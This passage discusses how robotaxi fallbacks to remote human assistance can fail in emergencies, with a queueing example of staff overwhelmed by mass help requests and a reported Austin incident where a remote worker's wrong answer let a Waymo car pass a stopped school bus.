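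Stopped cars can also block each other, as Stanford CIS notes, so the order in which people clear them matters. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could get in the way of emergency crews in an earthquake, flood or fire. The outage also affected mobile networks, which a car may need in order to contact a person.

These problems arise because many systems can need the fallback at once. If staff can help 100 cars a minute and 120 cars a minute request help, 600 cars will be waiting after half an hour. An operator who plans for the average number of requests will have too few staff in the emergencies that matter most.

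Remote workers make mistakes too. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waiting would have been safe, so the car should have required stronger evidence than one person's answer before moving.
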